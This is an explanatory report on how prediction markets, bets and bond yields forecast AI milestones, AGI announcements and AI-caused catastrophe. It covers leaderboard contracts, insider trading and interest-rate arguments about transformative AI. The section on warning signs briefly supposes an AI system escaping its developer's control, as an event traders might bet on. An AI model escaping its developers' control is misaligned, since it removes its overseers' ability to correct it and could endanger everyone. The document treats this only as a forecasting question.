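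Prophet Arena's results show that a forecaster can be better calibrated than the market and still lose money. GPT-5's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 4.2 percentage points on average, compared with 6.9 for Kalshi's prices. Yet a simulated trader who followed GPT-5 lost 5.7 cents per dollar bet. The trader had to bet $1 on every contract, even when the forecast and the price were almost the same, so a more selective trader might have lost less.

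## Markets on AI milestones

Recalibrating a price requires many past contracts of the same kind, and there are few on AI. Technology contracts accounted for only 1.1% of the money spent on Polymarket up to March 2026, according to Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe. That was $260 million across 1,016 events, compared with $8.7 billion on sports.

Many AI forecasts that commentators credit to "prediction markets" also come from sites where no one bets real money. The best-known dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can) are Metaculus forecasts. Most of the percentages on AI solving famous mathematical problems come from Manifold's play-money traders.

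### Contracts on the best model

On 13 October 2026, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having the best AI model at the end of the month (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). Anthropic had 23%, and OpenAI had less than 1%.

"Best" has a narrow meaning in these contracts. The rules for the year-end version, listed in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, refer to Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. If the other tie-breaks fail, the company that comes first in the alphabet wins. A 2025 contract in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* specified scores with "style control", which adjusts for the length and formatting of answers and can change which company leads.

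Companies can influence the ranking too. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena before releasing Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will rank higher than its typical version would. A trader has to predict both this behavior and the quality of the models.

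Some of the prices rest on so little trading that they barely count as forecasts. In late July 2026, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed year-end contracts for Google at 12 cents, with $1,400 traded, and for OpenAI at 9 cents, with $194 traded. A contract on an unnamed "Company B" was at 50 cents with no trades.

A similar Kalshi contract on coding ability pays according to which company has the highest coding average on the benchmark LiveBench at 10 a.m. Eastern time on 31 December 2026. In late August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led OpenAI's best model by two points, and traders were bidding nearly 60 cents for Anthropic, according to 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026). A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic a 35% chance and OpenAI 37%. Seven of them thought a new OpenAI coding model was the most likely thing to change the result.

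The panel also gave a 9.5% chance that a company Kalshi hadn't listed would win, in which case all nine YES contracts would pay nothing. This was realistic, because the unlisted company Abacus.AI was already fifth. If the panel was right, the nine contracts together were worth about 90 cents, not $1.

A forecaster can use a leaderboard's history to build a simple statistical model for contracts like this. Suppose the lead passes to another company at random, once every six months on average. The current leader then has an e^(−4/6), or 51%, chance of keeping the lead for four months. The forecaster would have to estimate the true rate from past rankings, but could do so in an afternoon.

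### Forecasts of famous proofs

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) describes the reaction. Days before the announcement, Metaculus's central estimate for a proof was 2035, and a month before that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 (Häggström, 2026, *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*).

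Forecasters had a warning on 6 October, when OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each solving an important open problem, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that the Metaculus estimate had moved earlier since July, when it was in the 2040s. He adds that many Metaculus users don't update their forecasts, and that an up-to-date estimate would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

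A forecast can be reasonable even if the event happens long before the median date, since an event with a constant 4% chance each year may happen in the first year. But if the July median was 2045 and the yearly chance was constant, the forecast implied only about a 1% chance of a proof by late November. Specialists also saw no sign of a proof that summer. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved" than a week earlier.

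The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* attracted 173 traders. Fewer people traded on Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* (20 traders) and *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* (24 traders). Manifold also listed *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?*. On Kalshi, traders could bet real money on the Clay Institute's next award, at prices listed in Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*, and on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

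| Date | Question | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | AI solves a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030 | 31% | Manifold |
| October 2025 | No proof of Riemann by 2028 | 86% | Manifold |
| December 2025 | OpenAI first to prove Riemann, before 2027 | 5% | Manifold |
| February 2026 | No proof of Riemann by 2028 | 75% | Manifold |
| March 2026 | OpenAI first to prove Riemann, before 2027 | 3% | Manifold |
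| April 2026 | AI solves one of 129 major conjectures before 2027 | 29% | Manifold |
| June 2026 | Millennium Prize awarded before 2028 | 13% | Solflare (Kalshi price) |
| June 2026 | Millennium Prize awarded before 2030 | 38% | Solflare (Kalshi price) |
| Mid-November 2026 | P versus NP resolved before 2028 | 5% | Mowshowitz (Kalshi price) |
| Late November 2026 | P versus NP resolved before 2028 | Over 50% | Mowshowitz (Kalshi price) |

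Most of these forecasts look too pessimistic about AI, but the wording makes several of them hard to score. The 3% forecast for OpenAI has an excellent Brier score because Anthropic published first. The 86% for "no proof" wasn't really a probability. If nobody proves the hypothesis, the market resolves as N/A and Manifold refunds everyone, so traders who bought "no proof" could at best get their money back.

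The Clay contract pays only if the institute awards the prize. The institute's rules require a solution to be published and then remain accepted for two years before it considers an award, so even a trader who had known in June that a proof was coming in November would have had good reason not to pay 13 cents for an award before 2028. The "before 2030" contract was a better purchase. Traders may also have lost interest in the prize slightly too early. According to Octagon AI, Kalshi's prize contract began at 20%, briefly reached 40% in early February 2026 and had fallen to 15% by the spring.

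The price in the P versus NP market rose at least tenfold in about a week, after the Riemann proof and proofs from OpenAI and Anthropic on a related problem. Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, although he thinks the old price was too low. Traders also gave a 16% chance to a verified solution by the end of 2026, then 37 days away, which he considers too high. Real-money markets at least respond quickly to news, but they may overshoot.

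### Too slow or too fast

The clearest earlier test came in July 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal (AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026)). In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold by 2025, and AI experts had given it 8.6%. Both forecasts were far too low, though the experts' probability was almost four times the superforecasters'.

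Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found the same ranking. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

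Some forecasters have clearly overestimated the pace of AI progress. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI automating its own development and becoming superintelligent within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. At that pace, a milestone predicted to take 12 months would take 16. The scenario also forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best models were at about 75% that August.

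The errors in AI Forecast Ledger are also mostly optimistic. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions, and only the one about the Olympiad medal had come true. The other four, including Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, predicted too much too soon. This is consistent with Todd because the ledger collects the most prominent public predictions, which are unusually bold. Ordinary forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of progress since 2025.

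There are far fewer independent cases than questions about AI milestones. The Olympiad medal and the Riemann proof both depended on rapid progress in training models to reason, so a forecaster who underestimated that progress would have missed both. For example, if the errors on ten such questions had a correlation of 0.5, the ten would provide as much evidence as 1.8 independent questions. A forecaster who now moves every AI date earlier is therefore relying on little more than one surprise.

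### Extending a trend

The nearest thing to an election model here is a trend line. In March 2025, METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the length of software tasks the best models could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. If the current length is H₀ and it doubles every d months, then after t months it is

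H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

The best model in METR's report could handle tasks of about one hour. Reaching 16 hours would take four doublings, or 28 months at a doubling time of seven months. METR also noted that the doubling time appeared closer to four months for the most recent models, which would shorten the wait to 16 months.

To turn this into a probability, a forecaster needs to estimate how uncertain d is. If d follows a bell curve centered on 5.5 months with a standard deviation of 1 month, there is a 40% chance that d is below 5.25 months, the value needed to reach 16 hours within 21 months. The forecaster can compare that probability with a contract price, as with a poll-based forecast. The probability depends heavily on the center of the curve, just as an election forecast depends on the expected lead. Moving the center to 4.5 months raises the probability to 77%.

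The faster trend did better at first. Nine months later, METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a very wide margin of error. Doubling every four months had implied 4.8 hours, and doubling every seven months 2.4. Todd's March 2025 projection of the trend to the end of 2026 also turned out to be too slow.

Extrapolating a trend works best for contracts on a numerical threshold. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, so a forecaster can project the index forward and convert it into an expected score on one benchmark. Nobody had a comparable measure of how close AI was to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasters have to guess how hard such a problem is relative to those AI has already solved, and traders have no better method.

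#### Gold-medal rules

Even a simple achievement can be hard to define in a contract. Orrery's *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?* describes a Polymarket contract that refers to two outside competitions, the IMO Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize, to decide whether an AI has won gold. The first requires proofs in a form that a computer can check, and the second is for publicly shared AI models. A private model that wrote ordinary proofs, as Gemini Deep Think did in 2025, could score a gold medal without meeting either standard, so a trader could forecast the milestone correctly and still lose the bet.

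Release dates are clearer, but still somewhat ambiguous. Polymarket's contracts on new models have typically counted an open test version as a release, but not private access. Alpöge used a model that was already proving theorems before its release, so a contract on its release would still have been unresolved at that point.

### Employees who know the answer

Some employees of AI companies know release dates and unpublished results in advance, whereas nobody knows the result of an election in advance. According to Alpöge's timeline, the work on the generalized Riemann hypothesis was finished on 16 November, four days before the announcement. Anyone at Anthropic who knew during those four days could have made easy money on a contract about it. Basu and Sabin report a widespread suspicion that companies have more unannounced results. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was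 "virtually certain" they were withholding important discoveries in cryptography.

In at least one documented case, an AI company fired an employee for insider trading. *WIRED* reported in February 2026 that the employee had used OpenAI's confidential information on prediction markets. The best-known insider case did not involve AI. According to *Prediction Markets Redux*, a US soldier made about $400,000 on Polymarket by using classified knowledge of a planned raid in Venezuela. The paper says insider trading is likely to improve predictions but leave other bettors feeling cheated. Landymore (2026), in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, warns that such trades make the secrets behind them public. A sudden jump in the price of a release-date contract could likewise reveal a company's plans.

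To see how both effects arise, suppose the public thinks there is a 50% chance that a company will release a model by Friday, and 20% of takers are employees who know the answer. The other 80% buy YES or NO at random. If the release is coming, 60% of orders will be for YES, and if it isn't, 40% will be. A YES order should therefore raise the maker's estimate from 50% to 60%, so the maker has to charge at least 60 cents for YES to avoid losing money on average. A NO order should lower the estimate to 40%, so the maker will bid only 40 cents for YES.

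The price improves because each order carries information. After three more YES orders than NO orders, the correct estimate is 77%. But an ordinary trader now pays 60 cents for a contract that is worth 50 cents based on public information, and may stay away. The software writer Patrick McKenzie, quoted by Mowshowitz, said he didn't trade on P versus NP partly because he didn't think he heard better rumors than the people buying.

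If many ordinary traders leave, market makers face a higher share of insiders and must widen the spread further. The exchanges have reason to worry about this, since ordinary traders supply most of their business. A Fortune headline from spring 2026 described Kalshi and Polymarket as racing to ban insider trading. An effective ban would make trading fairer but also remove some of the best information from the price.

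### A contract on AGI by 2030

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* quotes the rules of Kalshi's contract on whether OpenAI will achieve AGI before 2030. The contract pays if OpenAI announces by 31 December 2029 that it has achieved AGI, and OpenAI is the source for the result. In April 2026 the price was 44%, with 26% for an announcement before 2028 and 15% for one before 2027. These prices imply that the chance of an announcement, if there has been none earlier, is about 13% a year from 2027 through 2029. Traders seem to have had little idea which year was most likely.

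In early 2026, Octagon AI listed the "before 2030" contract at 48 cents for YES and 57 cents for NO. The NO price implies a YES bid of 43 cents, so the spread was 5 cents. The later fall to 44% was within that spread and may not have reflected any change in traders' estimates.

Waiting widens the range much further. With 3.8 years to go, a dollar invested at 4% a year would grow to $1.16. Buying NO costs 58.7 cents, including Kalshi's taker fee, and that money would otherwise grow to 68.2 cents. The purchase makes sense only if the chance of no announcement is above 68.2%, meaning the chance of an announcement is below 32%.

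A YES buyer usually waits less, because the contract pays as soon as OpenAI makes the announcement. If an announcement is equally likely at any point before the deadline, buying YES makes sense only if the chance of an announcement is above about 54%. Anyone whose estimate is between 32% and 54% has no reason to trade. The table adds Kalshi's interest of 3.25%, assuming the price stays the same until resolution.

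| Return available elsewhere | Interest from Kalshi | Estimates that lead to no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | None | 32–54% |
| 4% a year | 3.25% | 38–49% |
| 10% a year | 3.25% | 23–55% |

This contract depends on whether OpenAI announces AGI, so even a perfect estimate of its outcome would not give the probability of AGI. If OpenAI would announce AGI 80% of the time when it had reached it and 20% of the time when it hadn't, a 44% chance of an announcement implies a 40% chance that OpenAI reaches AGI. If the first rate is 50% and the second is still 20%, the same 44% implies an 80% chance. With rates of 90% and 35%, it implies about 16%. Another company could also reach AGI first.

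### Contracts close to resolution

These problems shrink as the deadline approaches. On 13 October, tying up 70 cents in the Google contract until the end of the month cost about 0.1 cents in lost interest. The leaderboard was public and would be checked on a fixed date, and anyone with inside knowledge of an upcoming release had a strong incentive to trade. Such a price deserves more weight than an outsider's general view of which company is ahead, provided that people are trading.

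Volume and spreads give a quick check on how precise a market's displayed probability is. In Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?*, a November 2026 contract put the chance of a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $1.75 trillion at 66%, and the whole set of contracts had drawn $319,365 of trading. YES cost 68.3 cents and NO cost 37.3 cents, so the bid for YES was 62.7 cents. Although this market had hundreds of times more trading than the July contracts on the best model, the displayed 66% is better read as a range of 63% to 68%.

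For a milestone several years away, the price is better treated as one rough estimate among several. A forecaster can start with a trend where one exists, widen the uncertainty to allow for the large misses of 2025 and 2026, and use the price mainly to check whether the result is far enough from it that traders would have reason to correct the gap. At the early 2026 prices for the AGI contract, an estimate of 40% would have given no reason to doubt the market, while a forecaster who arrived at 10% would have had reason either to buy NO or to look for a mistake.

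## Markets on AI catastrophe, and what interest rates say about advanced AI

If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to pay the people who bet on extinction, or to spend the money. We therefore can't learn the chance of extinction from the price of such a bet, however many people trade it.

### Why an extinction contract fails

The risk-premium formula shows the problem:

price = p·m₁ / [p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀]

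As before, m₁ is the value of an extra dollar if the event happens, and m₀ is its value if the event doesn't happen. As m₁ falls to zero, so does the price, whatever the true chance p is.

| Value of a dollar after the event, compared with otherwise | Price if the true chance is 5% | Price if the true chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 5 cents | 50 cents |
| One tenth | 0.5 cents | 9 cents |
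| One hundredth | 0.05 cents | 1 cent |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

In practice the price of YES can stay above zero, because pushing it down means buying NO and waiting for the payout. NO and a savings account would both be worthless after extinction, so the chance of extinction doesn't affect which is the better investment. With five years to go and savings earning 4% a year, NO is better only if YES costs more than 17.8 cents, whether the trader puts the risk at 1% or 60%. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) give the general rule in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay on the same date doesn't depend on the chance that money will be worthless by then.

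Play-money prices have the same weakness. In September 2024, Manifold showed a 7% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. A nearly identical market, which would cancel all trades in 2027, showed 12%. Buyers of NO could profit in the first market, but those who held until the cancellation in the second would at best get their money back. This may be why the second market's price was higher.

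### Disasters with survivors

After a lesser disaster, m₁ depends on how badly people need money and on whether the exchange and the banks still work. Suppose a disaster has a 5% chance and would make a dollar four times as valuable to the traders. The contract costs about 17 cents if payment is certain and 2 cents if the chance of payment is 10%. At a 25% chance, the two distortions cancel out and the price is correct, but nobody could tell that from the price alone.

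Extinction risk can also distort the prices of contracts on other events. *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if a die lands above 3. Humanity has a 10% chance of going extinct if it does and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The contract pays in 45% of cases, loses in 30%, and never settles in the other 25% because humanity is extinct. It is therefore worth 0.45 / 0.75, or 60 cents, although the true chance of a high roll is 50%. By the same logic, a contract on a treaty that makes AI safer would cost slightly too much, and one on a dangerous AI development would cost slightly too little.

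### Attempts to repair the bet

#### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky avoided the payment problem in a bet they made in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2017) that the pessimist gets extra money to spend before the end, and the optimist profits if the end doesn't come.

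This bet is a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. No loan has to be repaid if the world ends, so a pessimist should look for the one with the lowest interest rate. Someone with savings could spend $100 of them instead. If those savings would have grown by 2% a year after inflation, that person would have $129 less in 2030, compared with $200 less under the bet.

The terms also don't imply a single probability of extinction. A pessimist who values a dollar equally now and in 2030 gains if the chance of extinction is above 50%. One who values a dollar now at 1.5 times a dollar in 2030 gains if it is above 25%. Caplan must also trust that Yudkowsky will have the money to pay him. Collateral would solve that problem, but a pessimist who has to lock up $200 to receive $100 has less to spend before the end than without the bet.

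Few people have made such bets. Caplan writes that nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn accepted a second one. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes another bet Colbourn took, a prepaid one for €10,000 that runs to the end of 2027. Colbourn thought that AGI was at most five years away and had a roughly 90% chance of causing doom. The other bettor put the risk of extinction at one in 10 million a year. Both accepted the same terms, so an observer can't learn much about the actual risk from those terms.

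#### Warning signs and refuges

Traders could instead bet on an event that would come before a catastrophe and leave the exchange working, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. If a contract paying $1 after such an escape cost 20 cents, implying a 20% chance, forecasters would still need to estimate how often an escape leads to catastrophe. An estimate of 1% gives a 0.2% chance of catastrophe by this route, while an estimate of 50% gives 10%. The contract's price can't show which estimate is right, and a catastrophe might also happen without an escape first.

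*Futarchy xrisks and near misses* argues that the larger problem is that people are very irrational about these risks and markets can do little to correct them. Suppose a trader sells contracts every year for 1 cent that pay $1 if a disaster happens, when the true yearly chance is 3%. The trader loses money on average, but has a 74% chance of making a profit ten years in a row and looking like an expert.

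The same post mentions Robin Hanson's idea of trading tickets to refuges, because the tickets would be valuable during a disaster. Ticket prices should rise with the risk, but they would also depend on whether the refuge would work, and a refuge offers little protection against an AI that is able and willing to kill everyone.

People can also bet on changes that would leave them alive to collect. In Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. However, this bet combines abundance and disaster in one contract.

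#### Predicting other forecasters

Forecasters can also bet on what experts will say about extinction. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* depends on the next large survey of AI experts. In May 2026, traders gave a 69% chance that the median expert would put the probability of an extremely bad outcome above 5%. This market can resolve on time, but it rewards traders for predicting what experts believe, even if the experts are all wrong in the same way.

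Metaculus has questions directly about extinction. According to a comment on Astral Codex Ten, it encourages forecasters to give their true beliefs when a question's incentives are biased. Under the Brier score, someone who believes the chance of extinction is 10% and says so gets 0.01 if humanity survives, while someone who says 0% gets a perfect 0. The second forecaster scores better in every outcome where anyone is left to check. The forecasts can still be useful, but only because forecasters choose to be honest.

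### The interest-rate argument

Interest rates avoid one of these problems because they compare a dollar today with a dollar in the future, and today's dollar is worth something even if the world later ends. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this to look for investors' expectations in the bond market, which is far larger than any prediction market. Their argument has five steps:

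1. Transformative AI would either raise economic growth to at least 30% a year or, if its goals conflicted with ours, cause human extinction.
2. People who expect either outcome save less. Someone who will soon be rich has little reason to cut back now, and someone who will soon be dead has none.
3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates (rates after inflation) go up. Long-term rates should rise well before the AI arrives, because a 30-year loan made today covers the whole period.
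4. Bond prices combine investors' knowledge well, since anyone who knows better can profit.
5. Long-term real rates were low. In their original post, the US 30-year rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and Britain had sold a 50-year bond at −2.4% in 2021.

Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong.

The second and third steps rest on a standard equation:

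r = ρ + x + γg

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. (Chow and colleagues include x in ρ.) With ρ = 1%, γ = 1, no extinction risk and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%. If people become certain of 30% growth, it jumps to 31%.

Certainty makes a huge difference here. If there is a chance P of extinction before a bond matures in T years, and nothing else changes, the rate rises by only about −ln(1 − P) / T:

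| Chance of extinction before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year rate | Rise in 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

A chance of explosive growth has a similar effect if the growth would make people so rich that being repaid would hardly matter to them. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI within ten years, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 10% chance.

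#### Evidence that rates follow growth and risk

Chow and colleagues measured real interest rates directly, using inflation-linked bonds from the US, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were higher, economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years was also higher. Because these periods overlap, the data contain far fewer independent cases than the charts appear to show. They also compared interest rates with professional forecasts in 89 countries and again found that higher expected growth went with higher rates. Andrews and Farboodi note that earlier studies, using shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or even negative relationship.

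No country in these data grew at close to 30% a year for a decade, so conclusions about transformative AI depend mostly on the equation.

The evidence on extinction is more indirect. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. However, a person who may die young can still leave money to their children, which isn't possible after extinction.

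#### When the prediction fails

In theory, growth doesn't always raise interest rates. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which would lower rates. The risk of a disaster that leaves survivors can have the same effect, because savings would be especially valuable afterwards. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings desirable new products, for example, an extra dollar may stay as valuable as before, so people would keep saving. Chow and colleagues accept that exception but point out that extinction risk would still raise rates.

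### Bond yields around AI model releases

Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields moved around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the interest rate implied by its price. If investors saw the releases as bringing explosive growth or extinction closer, long-term yields should have risen.

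Bond yields fell instead, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was due to chance, the researchers repeated the analysis with random dates from the same years. The fall was statistically significant over a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.04 after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but not over 30 days (p = 0.13).

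They then sorted the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved around each one. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. Yields fell mainly in the first group, where the fall was significant over both windows. That makes coincidence less likely, although more than half of the releases came in 2025 and their windows overlap.

Taken literally, the equation implies that each release lowered either expected annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the second effect adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start out believing that the yearly chance was at least 2.9%. It is hard to believe that better AI models steadily lowered their estimate of that chance.

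Other explanations allow good news about AI to lower yields:

- Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. But Andrews and Farboodi found no clear change in the cost of insuring against a US default.
- Caleb Maresca has modeled an economy in which AI enriches people who own risky assets and leaves the people who buy safe bonds worse off. The second group then saves more.
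- Ricardo Caballero argues that AI makes wealthy households richer, and they save much of the gain.

In *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, the investment firm PIMCO also expects that AI could lower real rates in the medium term, partly because worried people save more. Björkegren's (2025) findings in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* complicate all these accounts, because yields fell around releases of models that companies kept private but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

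The study is good evidence that bond investors react to AI, but their reaction was the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. That is a problem for inferring AI timelines from interest rates.

### Can the bond market be wrong?

#### Few investors think about it

Commenters on *AGI and the EMH*, a copy of the original post, debated whether traders analyze transformative AI at all. If they don't, low interest rates show only that traders haven't considered it. Chow and colleagues reply that such a large mispricing would leave at least $1 trillion of profit available in US government bonds alone, which should attract people who have analyzed it.

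That reply depends on how much money those people have. In a market this large, a few convinced investors can't move the price far before their bets become too risky for them. The reaction to model releases suggests that more than a few investors pay attention to AI, but it doesn't suggest that they have thought about extinction.

#### The bet takes years

An investor who expects transformative AI in 20 years can bet against long-term bonds now and profit when other investors come to share that view. A 30-year inflation-linked bond that made a single payment at the end and yielded 1.6% in late 2022 would have lost about a quarter of its real value by August 2026, when 30-year yields were around 3%, so a bet against it would have paid off within four years.

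But the same bet can lose a lot of money before it pays off. If the yield on such a bond falls by one point, its price rises by about 35%, and a trader who borrowed heavily to bet against it may have to close the position at a loss. A trader who expects extinction without warning also needs others to become alarmed early enough to leave time to spend the profit.

#### Rates move for other reasons

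*Are Low Rates Here to Stay*, by Rachel and Smith, attributes part of a worldwide fall of 4.5 percentage points in real interest rates to slower expected growth. It attributes more of the fall to changes in people's willingness to save and invest, including those due to aging populations and inequality. Chow and colleagues respond that growth of 30% a year would outweigh such influences, which is true if investors are confident that growth will come. But a 10% chance of extinction within 30 years would add less than half a percentage point to real rates, which is easy to miss among changes this large.

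### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a lot since Chow and colleagues first made their argument. The US 10-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. On 2 December 2026 it was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure from a few days later. In August, the 30-year rate was close to an 18-year high.

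The rise in bond yields is usually attributed partly to tech companies' borrowing for AI. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that companies such as Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, up from $108 billion in all of 2025. The analysts he quotes also mention large government deficits, solid growth and the end of central banks' bond purchases. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher* also attributes the rise to tech companies' borrowing. Wolfers (2026), in *Three Borrowers Walk Into The Bond Market*, discusses both the AI build-out and the US government, and warns against calling the rise a panic.

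What the current rate implies about transformative AI depends on which rate counts as normal. If the whole increase in the 10-year rate since 2022 came from fear of extinction, it would imply about a 12% chance of extinction within ten years. But with the values used above (ρ = 1% and γ = 1), the equation predicts a real rate of 2.9% even with ordinary growth of 1.9% a year and no extinction risk. On that reading, rates were unusually low in 2022 and have returned to normal.

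Household saving could help show whether higher interest rates come from expectations about AI or from corporate and government borrowing. People who expect AI to make them rich or kill them should save less, whereas higher rates caused by borrowing give households a reason to save more.
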